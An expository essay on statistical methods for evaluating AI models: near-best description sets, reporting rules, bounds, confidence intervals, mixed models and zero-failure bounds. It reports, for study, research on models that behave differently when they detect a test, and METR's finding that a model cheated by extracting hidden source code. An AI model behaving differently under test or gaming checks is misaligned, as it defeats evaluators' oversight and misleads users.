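If several descriptions remain after scoring, the evaluator can report one of them, report only the claims they share, or give a range. Statisticians face the same choice when several equations predict a data set equally well, and much of their work on it also applies to descriptions of an AI model.

### The near-best set

Many different equations often have about the same error. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film with four conflicting accounts of one crime. Suppose an analyst wants the best linear regression that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many of the resulting equations may have an error within 1% of the lowest. In Breiman's illustration, one equation uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27 and another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, so the analyst would draw completely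 different conclusions from them about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting point, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a formal definition. The analyst fixes a class of models F, a loss L that scores each model's predictions, and a reference model f_ref, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. The near-best set, or Rashomon set, is

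R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε},

which contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. Fisher and colleagues fix the reference in advance because nobody knows which model in the class is really best. With any reference from the class, the set contains everything that a set built around the best model would contain. On real data, they replace the expected loss with the average loss in the sample.

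The evaluator applies this to descriptions by letting F be the set of descriptions her vocabulary can express, the loss be total description length, and ε be her margin. A claim is shared if it is true under every description in the near-best set, and disputed if it is true under some and false under others.

For a numerical property, Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest values in the set. Their main example is how much a model relies on a variable. They measure this by scrambling the variable across the cases and dividing the loss after scrambling by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the loss. If the highest ratio in the set is low, no good model relies much on the variable, and if the lowest ratio is high, they all rely on it heavily.

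Suppose the evaluator scrambles the user's tone across the 120 runs of the constructed example, so that half the runs have the wrong tone. Encoding a result with the description "the model gives way to angry users" then takes 1.74 bits on average, up from 0.47, a ratio of 3.7. The ratio is 1 for "on medical questions", which doesn't depend on tone, and 2.4 for both descriptions that have two conditions. Reliance on tone therefore ranges from 1 to 3.7, and reliance on subject has the same range.

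Fisher and colleagues expect wide ranges like this when two variables carry the same information, because good models can then rely on either one. They suggest a second measure, which scrambles a variable only among cases that match on the other variable. In the constructed example, subject and tone always varied together, so the scrambling changes nothing and the ratio is 1 for both variables under all four descriptions. Neither variable gives further information about these results once the other is known.

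### From predictive models to descriptions of an AI model

Fisher and colleagues were in a position similar to an evaluator's when they studied COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, but they had its scores for people in a public set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida. They fitted a broad class of models to those scores. Each model that predicted the scores nearly as well as the best one was in effect a description of how COMPAS behaves. They asked how much such a model could rely on race and sex, and concluded that race, sex and potential proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores.

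Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, extends the idea to explanations in ordinary language. A small experiment in the paper illustrates shared and disputed claims. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula with four inputs, trained five kinds of model that all had low error, and measured how much each input contributed to their predictions. All five models correctly ranked credit inquiries first and credit history second. Three ranked credit utilisation above delinquencies, as the formula does, and two reversed the order. The true contributions of these last two inputs were almost equal, at 25 and 24 points, so the disagreement is unsurprising.

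But the analogy between predictive models and descriptions is weak in places. Much of the literature treats a large near-best set as an advantage. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) argue that a large set may well contain a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) criticises the standard practice of producing one model when users could choose among many. That makes sense for a bank that needs a credit model, because it will use whichever model it picks. An evaluator's choice of description has no effect on the AI model, and at most one of the four descriptions is right about both untested combinations, so the most convenient one may be false.

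A near-best set also depends on average performance over cases like those in the data. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that models can predict similarly in one region of inputs and diverge in another. This divergence may hardly matter if new cases mostly resemble the old ones. But the evaluator in the constructed example wants to know about a region where she has no results.

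An analyst can define all linear regressions with one formula and let a computer search them, but no comparable formula defines all the English sentences that might describe a model. Even for neural networks, Fisher and colleagues call computing their range an open problem. Li has language models write and revise the explanations, and proves that under stated conditions this procedure recovers the full set. Li applies it to tasks such as predicting which customers will leave, where an explanation can be scored by the predictions it leads to. An evaluator who asks people or a language model for candidate descriptions has no guarantee that the resulting list is complete.

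### Five rules and what they report

Suppose a customer asks how often the model would give way if the four combinations of subject and tone were equally common. The descriptions "on medical questions" and "to angry users" both imply 50%. "Only when the question is medical and the user is angry" implies 30%, and "when the question is medical or the user is angry, or both" implies 70%.

When the vocabulary has separate terms for subject and tone, a 3-bit margin keeps only the two one-condition descriptions. Both give the 50% average, so it is a shared claim, although they disagree about each untested combination. A 6-bit margin keeps all four descriptions. The table shows what the evaluator would report under each of five rules, for the equal mix and for a clinic whose patients are polite.

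| Rule | Equal mix, 3-bit margin | Equal mix, 6-bit margin | Medical questions from polite users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best description | 50% | 50% | 90% or 10%, depending on how she breaks the tie |
| Shared claims only | 50% | 30% to 70% | no single rate |
| Weighted average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bounds without a choice | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% | 0% to 100% |
| Most harmful description still standing | 50% | 70% | 90% |

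Reporting only the best description gives readers a claim that is easy to remember, such as "The model gives way to angry users," and that anyone with access to the model can try to refute. If the second-best description fits the results much worse, the evaluator loses little by leaving it out.

Readers who see only one description may treat it as a finding. Breiman studied delays in criminal cases in Colorado and showed the state's judges a decision tree, a chart that splits cases by one feature at a time. One split separated District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." In his experiments with trees, removing a random 2% or 3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error.

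Li proves a lower bound on the extra loss from relying on a single explanation. Suppose an explanation's loss is within ε of the truth's on the original cases, but in some region it is worse than the truth's by an average of at least δ. If a share λ of the cases moves into that region, the explanation's loss exceeds the truth's by at least λδ − ε. The same arithmetic applies to cases that were absent from the test. Suppose the evaluator reports "on medical questions" when the truth is "to angry users". Both descriptions fit the tested runs equally well, so ε is zero, and δ is about 2.5 bits per run for polite users with medical questions. If such users make up a fifth of later cases, the wrong description adds about 0.5 bits per run, which roughly doubles the average number of bits needed to encode a result.

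An evaluator who reports only the claims shared by every near-best description doesn't have to choose among those descriptions, because her claims are true if any one of the descriptions is true. Some experimental evidence also supports trusting agreement. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, simulated data with known relationships and tested how well two popular explanation methods recovered them. Models with nearly the same accuracy could produce very different explanations. Where their explanations agreed, the explanations were more likely to match the true relationships. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. This is a correlation, so good models can still agree on something false.

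The clinic learns very little from the claims that all the remaining descriptions share, because those descriptions disagree about polite patients. If the report makes no claim about polite patients, a reader could easily take that to mean the tests found no problem. Shared claims can also be very coarse. Rawal and colleagues describe two similar linear models, one with input weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. The first input matters more in both models, but that would also be true if it mattered a thousand times more. An evaluator who reports a shared ordering should therefore give the range of sizes as well.

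A weighted average often predicts better than any single candidate. Breiman reports an error of 12.4% for a single decision tree on a letter-recognition dataset and 3.4% for a "forest" of trees that vote. He also argues that combining many competing models makes the result more stable. If the weights match what the evaluator believes, the average is the best single forecast she can give.

But Breiman measured those errors on test cases like the ones he had used to grow the trees. In the constructed example, the results don't show which weights are right for the untested combinations. The equal mix averages 50% when the vocabulary has separate terms for subject and tone, 44% when it also has a joint term for angry medical users, and 31% when it has one term per combination. For polite medical users the average varies even more, from 50% down to 12%, so a clinic that accepts any rate below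 20% would adopt the model under the last vocabulary and reject it under the others.

Reporting bounds avoids the need for weights. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification. The analyst finds every value compatible with the data, then shows how each further assumption narrows the range. If the tested combinations contribute *T* to the overall rate, and a share *u* of the cases is untested, the overall rate lies between *T* and *T* + *u*. In the equal mix, the tested combinations contribute a quarter of 90% plus a quarter of 10%, or 25%, and half the cases are untested. The data alone therefore put the overall rate between 25% and 75%, ignoring sampling error in the two observed rates.

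If the evaluator adds the assumption that anger never makes the model less likely to give way, the range narrows only slightly, to between 27.5% and 72.5%. If she also assumes that the model is never less likely to give way on a medical question than on a history question, both untested rates must lie between 10% and 90%, and the range becomes 30% to 70%. Even plausible assumptions like these may be wrong, since the two small models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested reacted to an emotional appeal in opposite ways. Narrowing the range by 10 points may not be worth that risk.

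The width of the bounds depends on how much of the expected use the test covered, so the usual complaint that bounds are too wide to act on holds only in some cases. If the two tested combinations made up 90% of all cases, in equal shares, the same data would bound the overall rate between 45% and 55%. A range of 0% to 100% for polite patients gives the clinic no guidance about what to expect, but it does show that the evaluation provided no information about them. Some readers will take the midpoint of any range as the estimate, so the evaluator should state that the data don't make the midpoint more likely than other values in the range.

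It makes sense to report the most harmful description that still fits the results when an error in one direction would do much more harm than an error in the other. If a patient could be hurt because the model agreed with a false belief, the clinic needs to know that every result so far is compatible with a 90% rate of agreement. Reporting an average or a favoured description would not reliably warn the clinic of this.

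Which description is "most harmful" depends on the user, however. "On medical questions" is the worse description for the clinic but the better one for a school whose history pupils get angry. Worst cases for separate groups also can't be combined into an overall rate. With the 3-bit margin, the rate could be 90% for polite medical users or for angry history users, but not both. A reader who assumes 90% for both groups will calculate an overall rate of 70%, although both remaining descriptions predict 50%. The evaluator therefore has to find the worst case separately for each quantity she reports.

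The rule is also easy to abuse, because anyone can invent a worse description. If no user in the 120 runs mentioned a lawsuit, "The model gives way to angry medical users and to anyone who mentions a lawsuit" fits the runs as well as the other descriptions do. The evaluator could add the lawsuit clause for any model she tests, so the worst case is informative only within a class of descriptions that she fixed in advance.

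By default, it seems safest to report the claims that all the remaining descriptions share and give bounds where they disagree, since neither requires the evaluator to choose between descriptions that the data can't separate. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) similarly argues that describing the whole set of near-best models represents uncertainty more honestly than selecting one. A single description is still useful as a hypothesis to test, and a worst case helps readers who have to plan for one. The weighted average is the hardest to defend here, because the resulting number depends almost entirely on the vocabulary used for the descriptions.

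### The objection that nothing stays shared

A sceptic can object that a broad enough set of descriptions shares no claims. Suppose, in the style of Goodman's "grue", that one description matches all the observed rates until the day the test ends and predicts that the model always gives way afterwards. Another matches the same rates but predicts that the model never gives way afterwards. If both are in the near-best set, every claim about future behaviour is disputed.

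The objection is correct about an unrestricted set. The evaluator's reply is to declare which class of descriptions she considered, then show which claims drop out as she widens the margin or the class. In the constructed example, she could publish something like this:

| What the set allows | Overall rate in an equal mix | Claim that drops out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| One condition, subject or tone (3-bit margin) | 50% | none yet |
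| Also two conditions joined by "and" or "or" (6-bit margin) | 30% to 70% | exactly one untested combination has a high rate |
| Also any rates in the untested combinations | 25% to 75% | every rate is either 10% or 90% |
| Also one further feature that the test never separated from subject and tone | 12.5% to 87.5% | subject and tone are enough to predict the rate |
| Also behaviour that changes after the test | 0% to 100% | the tested cases keep their rates |

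The further feature could be message length. If the medical questions came from a complaints file and the history questions from a school quiz, the medical messages were probably longer. Subject, tone and length make eight combinations, and the evaluator tested two. More generally, if *k* two-valued features always varied together in the test, there are 2^*k* possible combinations. In an equal mix of them, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1/2^*k* to 1 − 1/2^*k*, given the test results. With five such features, the range is about 3% to 97%.

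But enlarging the set of descriptions affects some claims more than others. Any description with a single condition, whether on subject, tone, length or a fourth feature, applies to half of the combinations, so it predicts an overall rate of 50%. If the evaluator added a hundred more descriptions of this type, their predictions would conflict for every untested combination but still agree on the overall rate. Predictions of the overall rate would conflict only if the evaluator also allowed descriptions with more complicated conditions.

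Fisher and colleagues accept the same trade-off for predictive models. A more flexible model class produces a larger set of near-best models and wider, more conservative bounds. In return, their range doesn't depend on which fitting procedure an analyst used, and they expect it to be less sensitive to analysts' other individual choices.

Declaring the class doesn't prove that it is the right one. A reader who finds "medical or angry, or both" plausible should reject the 50% claim and accept the range of 30% to 70%. The declaration lets that reader see where they disagree with the evaluator, which would be difficult if she had reported only her preferred margin.

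### Descriptions nobody listed

An evaluator's claims can be true even if her class of descriptions leaves out the true one. Fisher and colleagues state that their range still covers the true value if at least one well-performing model in the class matches the process that generated the data *on the quantity in question*. In their COMPAS study, they assume that some model in their class uses race and sex to the same degree as the real program.

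Suppose the model actually gives way to polite medical users 60% of the time and to angry history users 40% of the time. None of the four descriptions predicts these rates. Both remaining descriptions are wrong about both untested combinations, but their shared claim of 50% for an equal mix is still true because the errors cancel. The evaluator can't tell from the 120 runs whether this has happened. She should therefore state the class of descriptions along with the claim, for example by writing that the rate is 50% if either subject or tone alone determines how the model behaves.

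She can sometimes detect that a description is missing. Suppose every listed description predicts that the model will give way 90% of the time on each medical question from an angry user. If it always gives way on some of those questions and never on others, something else must affect the outcome. This check can't reveal a missing description that matches the listed ones in the tested cases but differs elsewhere.

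Descriptions that mention the test itself are the hardest to rule out. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given the conversation so far and any other information available to the model. Some of that information may be correlated with being tested, such as a standard form of prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

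- The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
- The possible policies include some that depend on signs of being tested.
- At least two possible policies behave identically throughout the tested interactions and differently elsewhere.

No behavioural test confined to those interactions can tell these two policies apart. As with the four descriptions, policies that match at every step of every tested interaction give every possible set of results the same probability, so no method of analysing the results can do better than chance at deciding which policy produced them. Good behaviour in the test shows only that the policy is one of those that behave well there.

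The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, that an indistinguishable rival policy exists. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional and explicitly does not claim that behavioural tests are useless or that a compliant model is deceptive. The theorem gives no probability that a particular model has such a policy, and restricting the possible policies could make the true one identifiable again.

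A model can follow a policy of this kind without understanding that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro simulated agents crossing a grid with deadly lava. One agent avoided lava whether or not it saw guardrails, while another took risky shortcuts when there were few guardrails. In the test layouts, where guardrails always marked the safe bridge, the two agents failed in 0.009% and 0.008% of 100,000 episodes each, respectively. In layouts where guardrails appeared only half the time, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary training methods to fine-tune a small language model to follow one harmless rule when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they did not. This shows that such methods can produce a policy of this kind, but because the training aimed for this behaviour, the result isn't evidence of how often such policies arise unintentionally.

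For the constructed example, the theorem means that even the range of 25% to 75% depends on the assumption that the model will treat the tested combinations the same way in use. Without that assumption, the range is 0% to 100% for any model and any results. The rule of reporting the most harmful remaining description would then lead to the same report for every model, that it always gives way outside the test.

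The evaluator can make the assumption more credible by making the test look more like real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound that shows why. If test and use are equally likely beforehand, and *I* is the information the model's observations give about which one it is in, then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2*I*), with *I* in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If *I* is 0.005 nats, the rate of giving way can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

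In the constructed example, the model's observations reveal far more than that, because a medical question from a polite user can't have come from the test. For an equal mix of the four combinations in use, *I* is about 0.22 nats, which allows a difference of up to 66 points. Testing the missing combinations would remove this source of information, but there may be others, such as the wording of the instructions or the time between messages. An evaluator could train a classifier to distinguish test conversations from real ones. If it succeeds, the conversations contain cues that the model could use, but a failure doesn't rule out such cues, because the classifier may have missed them.

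## Statistical uncertainty about cases that were not tested

The bounds of 25% to 75% for an equal mix of the four combinations treat the two observed rates, 90% and 10%, as exact, but another 60 runs of each tested combination would give slightly different counts. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, which covers much less of what could be wrong with a number than many readers assume.

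A reported rate is uncertain for at least three reasons. The model's output varies, so asking the same questions again would give a different count. The evaluator could have picked other questions. She could also have analysed the same results differently, with another description, scoring rule or statistical model. More runs reduce the error from run-to-run variation, and more questions reduce the error from sampling, but neither helps her choose an analysis. An ordinary interval covers run-to-run variation alone or, if she calculates it suitably, the sampling of questions as well.

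*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Collecting more data within one design averages out variation across questions, wordings and runs, but it does not change the effect of the scoring method or of the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. The paper therefore recommends reporting results under other design choices alongside the main estimate.

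### The interval around 54 of 60

When 54 of 60 runs show the behaviour, the standard exact 95% interval for the true rate is 79.5% to 96.2%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, 54 or more of 60 runs would show the behaviour only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, 54 or fewer would show it only 2.5% of the time. If someone repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. "Exact" describes only the arithmetic, which uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation. The calculation still assumes that the 60 runs are independent draws from the cases of interest, which are medical questions from angry users.

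The same calculation for 6 of 60 gives 3.8% to 20.5%. Using the limits of both intervals to calculate the bounds for the equal mix widens those bounds to about 21% to 79%. Sampling error therefore adds about 8 points to a range that was already 50 points wide because two combinations were not tested.

### Repeated runs and related cases

Whether the 60 runs count as independent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's true rate of giving way on question *i*, and suppose she runs *n* questions *K* times each. If she cares only about those *n* questions, the variance of her observed rate is

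W / (*nK*),

where W is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), the variance between runs of the same question. If she wants the rate for a larger population of questions, from which she drew these *n* at random, the variance is

B / *n* + W / (*nK*),

where B is the variance of *p*ᵢ across questions. Repeating the runs reduces only the term with W.

Suppose that the average rate is 90% and that *p*ᵢ has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions. B is then 0.04. B and W always add up to 0.9 × 0.1, so W is 0.05. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

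| Design | For the tested questions | For similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 questions, 1 run each | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 6 questions, 10 runs each | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 60 questions, 10 runs each | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 60 questions, unlimited runs | 0 | 2.6 |

With 60 runs in total, testing six questions ten times each is as accurate as testing sixty questions once each for estimating the rate on the tested questions. For estimating the rate on similar questions that were not tested, the six-question design has more than twice the error. An evaluator who runs each question only once can estimate the sum of B and W but can't separate them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs per case for this reason.

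Runs of the same question form a cluster. If each cluster has *m* runs, and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same cluster, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if all runs were independent. Here ρ is B / (B + W), or 0.44. With ten runs per question, the factor is about 5, so 60 runs carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. An exact interval for 11 of 12, which is nearly the same observed rate, runs from 62% to almost 100%.

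Clusters also arise when an evaluator writes many questions from one template or takes several cases from one source. In Reynolds's invented test of a legal research assistant, the evaluator takes only one request from each client file, but the same lawyers review many of the files. Reynolds therefore says that a real study should allow for clustering in its uncertainty analysis.

How a model's results vary within and between questions can matter as much as the average. Suppose the evaluator used six questions with ten runs each, and the model gave way every time on five of them and four times on the other. She would count 54 of 60, the same total as if it gave way nine times on every question. In the first case she could look for what is special about the sixth question, but in the second no question would stand out. Princeton researchers make this point about AI agents in *Comment on NIST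 AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), arguing that a developer can work around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not one with the same accuracy that fails different tasks on each run.

The researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times, for a total of over 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Wrong answer keys had distorted some scores. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

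### NIST's statistical model

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report on which of these uncertainties a benchmark score should include. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The two columns of the table above show the same distinction for the rate of giving way.

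Many evaluators report one average and one standard error without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √*n*. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this formula gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences between questions as a source of error, which they aren't if the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a developer may be right that one model beats another "on this benchmark" but have only weak evidence that it would win on a fresh set of similar questions.

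NIST also recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, which other fields have used for a long time. For one AI model and a yes-or-no outcome, the standard logistic version is

log(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)) = μ + *u*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

Here μ sets the overall level and *u*ᵢ is how far question *i* differs from it. Given *p*ᵢ, each run of the question is an independent draw. When evaluators fit several AI models together, each model has its own μ but all share the same *u*ᵢ, so the *u*ᵢ measure how hard each question is. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly and under several conditions, so it includes a term like *u*ᵢ for every prompt.

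To get generalised accuracy from this equation, the evaluator must average *p*ᵢ over the distribution of *u*ᵢ, not just set *u*ᵢ to 0. With μ = 3 and σ = 2, for example, the rate on a question with *u*ᵢ = 0 is 95%, but the average over all questions is 87%, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones can raise it.

The equation also gives the share of the variance that lies between questions, which is σ² / (σ² + π²/3). The term π²/3, about 3.29, is the fixed variance within a question on the log-odds scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists judged human and AI reviews of research papers, used this formula with papers in place of questions. Between 25% and 29% of the variance lay between papers, so two comments on the same paper were far from independent.

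Keller and colleagues fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of the language models scored about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. One task involves answering questions about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent on each table question, and their performance varied more between questions. For a single model, each of these differences implies the other, because the variance between questions (B) and the variance within questions (W) must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. Repeating runs therefore improves the estimate of generalised accuracy more for the logic task, where more of the variance lies within questions.

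The estimated difficulties also showed that chemistry was especially hard for the tested models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The difficulty labels supplied by the question writers had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who used those labels to choose a representative sample might therefore get one that isn't representative for AI models.

NIST reports that a well-specified mixed model gives similar estimates of generalised accuracy to a plain average, with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the model relies on extra assumptions, such as the normal distribution of *u*ᵢ. An evaluator can check that assumption against the data if she has many questions, but can barely test it with six. NIST advises evaluators to say which accuracy they are estimating, adopt a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions,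 but doesn't recommend one formula for every evaluation.

The assumption that most needs checking is that the tested questions are a random sample of "similar" ones. Benchmark authors rarely draw their questions from a list of everything users might ask. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, add that authors usually write only one wording of each question and never observe the wordings real users would choose. The interval then covers other wordings only if the evaluator assumes the effects of wording average out to zero.

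A mixed model can't fill in the missing combinations of the constructed example either. Suppose the evaluator adds one coefficient for medical questions and another for angry users:

log-odds of giving way = μ + β₁ × medical + β₂ × angry + *u*ᵢ.

Leaving *u*ᵢ aside for simplicity, the estimates are about −2.2 for μ, which is the log-odds of 10%, and about 4.4 for β₁ + β₂. The results don't restrict how the 4.4 divides between the two coefficients. The predicted rate for medical questions from polite users is 90% if all of it belongs to β₁, 10% if all of it belongs to β₂, and 50% if it is split evenly. Some statistical software drops one of the two terms. If it dropped the tone term, it would report a coefficient of 4.4 for subject with an interval of roughly 3.2 to 5.6, which looks like firm evidence that the subject matters and the tone doesn't. But the software may have chosen which term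 to keep by the order in which she typed the variables.

### What a test with no failures can show

Evaluators who test for rare but serious behaviour often see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator can rule out, at the 95% level, every value of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value she can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound is

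*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. The bound is 4.9% after 60 clean runs and 1.5% after 200. To show that a rate is below one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 clean runs. In one case in Reynolds's invented legal test, none of 200 final memos contains an unresolvable citation, and Reynolds warns that this doesn't establish a rate of zero.

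The derivation assumes that the runs are independent random draws from the cases the claim covers. Suppose that 60 clean runs come from six questions with ten runs each, and the model always behaves the same way on a given question. The evaluator has then learned about only six questions, so the bound on the share of questions that cause a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. If all 60 runs had polite users asking history questions, the bound for polite users asking medical questions is still 100%.

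Random sampling provides a statistical guarantee without any assumption about how the model works. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out that this guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the evaluator sampled. They calculate how many samples an evaluator needs to estimate a model's average loss to within ε in each of *m* environments. If the environments have nothing in common, the number grows in proportion to *m*/ε², so results from some of them don't reduce the number of samples needed from the rest.

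If the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw all her cases from one common distribution and weight each result by the case's probability in the environment of interest divided by its probability in the common distribution. If these ratios stay moderate, the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of *m*. This method doesn't work for the 120 runs of the constructed example, because medical questions from polite users had probability zero in that test, so the ratio has a zero in the denominator. The evaluator would have had to give that combination at least a small share of the runs.

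Wu and colleagues prove that testing can fail to establish that a model *never* does something, even for simple systems such as logic circuits of limited size, because a fixed model can have all its errors on inputs that nobody tries. No test can reliably tell a perfect circuit from one with M errors if the number of queries is far below the number of possible inputs divided by M. Suppose that 100 out of a million possible conversations trigger a behaviour. A random test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing all of them. If it does miss them, the zero-failure bound is 0.3%, which is correct, since the true rate is 0.01%. But the bound does not establish that the behaviour never occurs, and a user who can search for the 100 conversations may care only about whether it ever does.

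### What an average can hide

Even a precise and representative average can hide large changes in individual cases. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions and measured whether the answers changed. They tested eight models on four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each.

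If δᵢ is the change in the success rate on question *i*, the net change in accuracy is the average of δᵢ, and the item-level change is the average of |δᵢ|, which ignores direction. Across the 32 pairs of model and benchmark, Reynolds reports a median absolute net change of 0.68 percentage points and a median item-level change of 6.78 percentage points. Reynolds adds that the comparisons are not independent confirmations, because they share questions and include related models.

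Part of the seven points is run-to-run variation. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and the extra text has no effect, two sets of 20 runs would still differ by about 13 points on average, and taking absolute values prevents such differences from cancelling. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by comparing random groups of runs that all lack the extra text, and subtract it. After this correction, the median item-level change is about 4 points, which is still around six times the median net change. A reader who took the full .0678 as the effect of the extra text would overstate it considerably.

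The contrast is clearest in GPT-4.1's results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Its overall accuracy was unchanged to the nearest tenth of a point, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 19.7 points after correcting for noise, and 30.7 points without the correction. Part of the uncorrected loss is a selection effect, because questions on which the model did badly by chance are more likely to land in the worst tenth. When Zhang and colleagues used half the runs to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, it was 23.5 points. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the noise-corrected loss to 6.4 points.

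The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00. Noise doesn't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs into halves, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average. An evaluator therefore can't use one model's results to predict which questions will be affected for another.

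*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in public results for models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those 145, one model was right and the other wrong on more than 7% of the questions. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right. A standard test for a difference in accuracy correctly gave a *p*-value of 1.0, because the accuracies were equal.

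*Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts an index used to measure change in people to decide whether a model's success rate on an individual question has really changed. The index divides the change in score by the standard error of the difference. If a model succeeds on a question in 4 of 10 runs before an update and 8 of 10 after it, the change is 40 points and its standard error is about 20, so the ratio is about 2, just past the usual cut-off of 1.96. About 25 of 500 unchanged questions would pass that cut-off by chance, so an evaluator who lists every question beyond it should expect some false alarms.

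A small item-level change isn't necessarily reassuring either. Reynolds constructs a set of 100 questions on which nothing changes between two conditions, so every measure of change is zero, but ten of the questions have a serious expected loss of 0.8 in both.

### When the choice of analysis changes the result

The choice of scorer can limit precision no matter how many test cases are added. *Ask Which, Not How Good* separates the variance of a score into parts for the system under test, the test items, the AI judges and their interactions. A judge may favour one system's style, and that preference averages out only when the evaluator adds judges, not items. Suppose such preferences have a standard deviation of 2 points. With a single judge, the smallest difference between two systems that the evaluator can reliably detect is then 1.96 × √2 × 2, or about 5.5 points, however many items she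 uses.

The choice of statistical model can also affect the estimate. A plain average treats every question as equally informative, while the capability curves described earlier can give more weight to questions that separate strong systems from weak ones. As Jo and Wilson note, two systems with equal accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates if they miss different questions. They also show empirically that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. An interval calculated under one set of assumptions doesn't include how much the result would change under another.

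METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a striking case in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the horizon under three ways of scoring those runs:

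| Runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper limit of the standard interval is only 8 times its lower limit. If METR had published only the standard result with its interval, readers could not have seen that the scoring rule mattered more than the sampling error.

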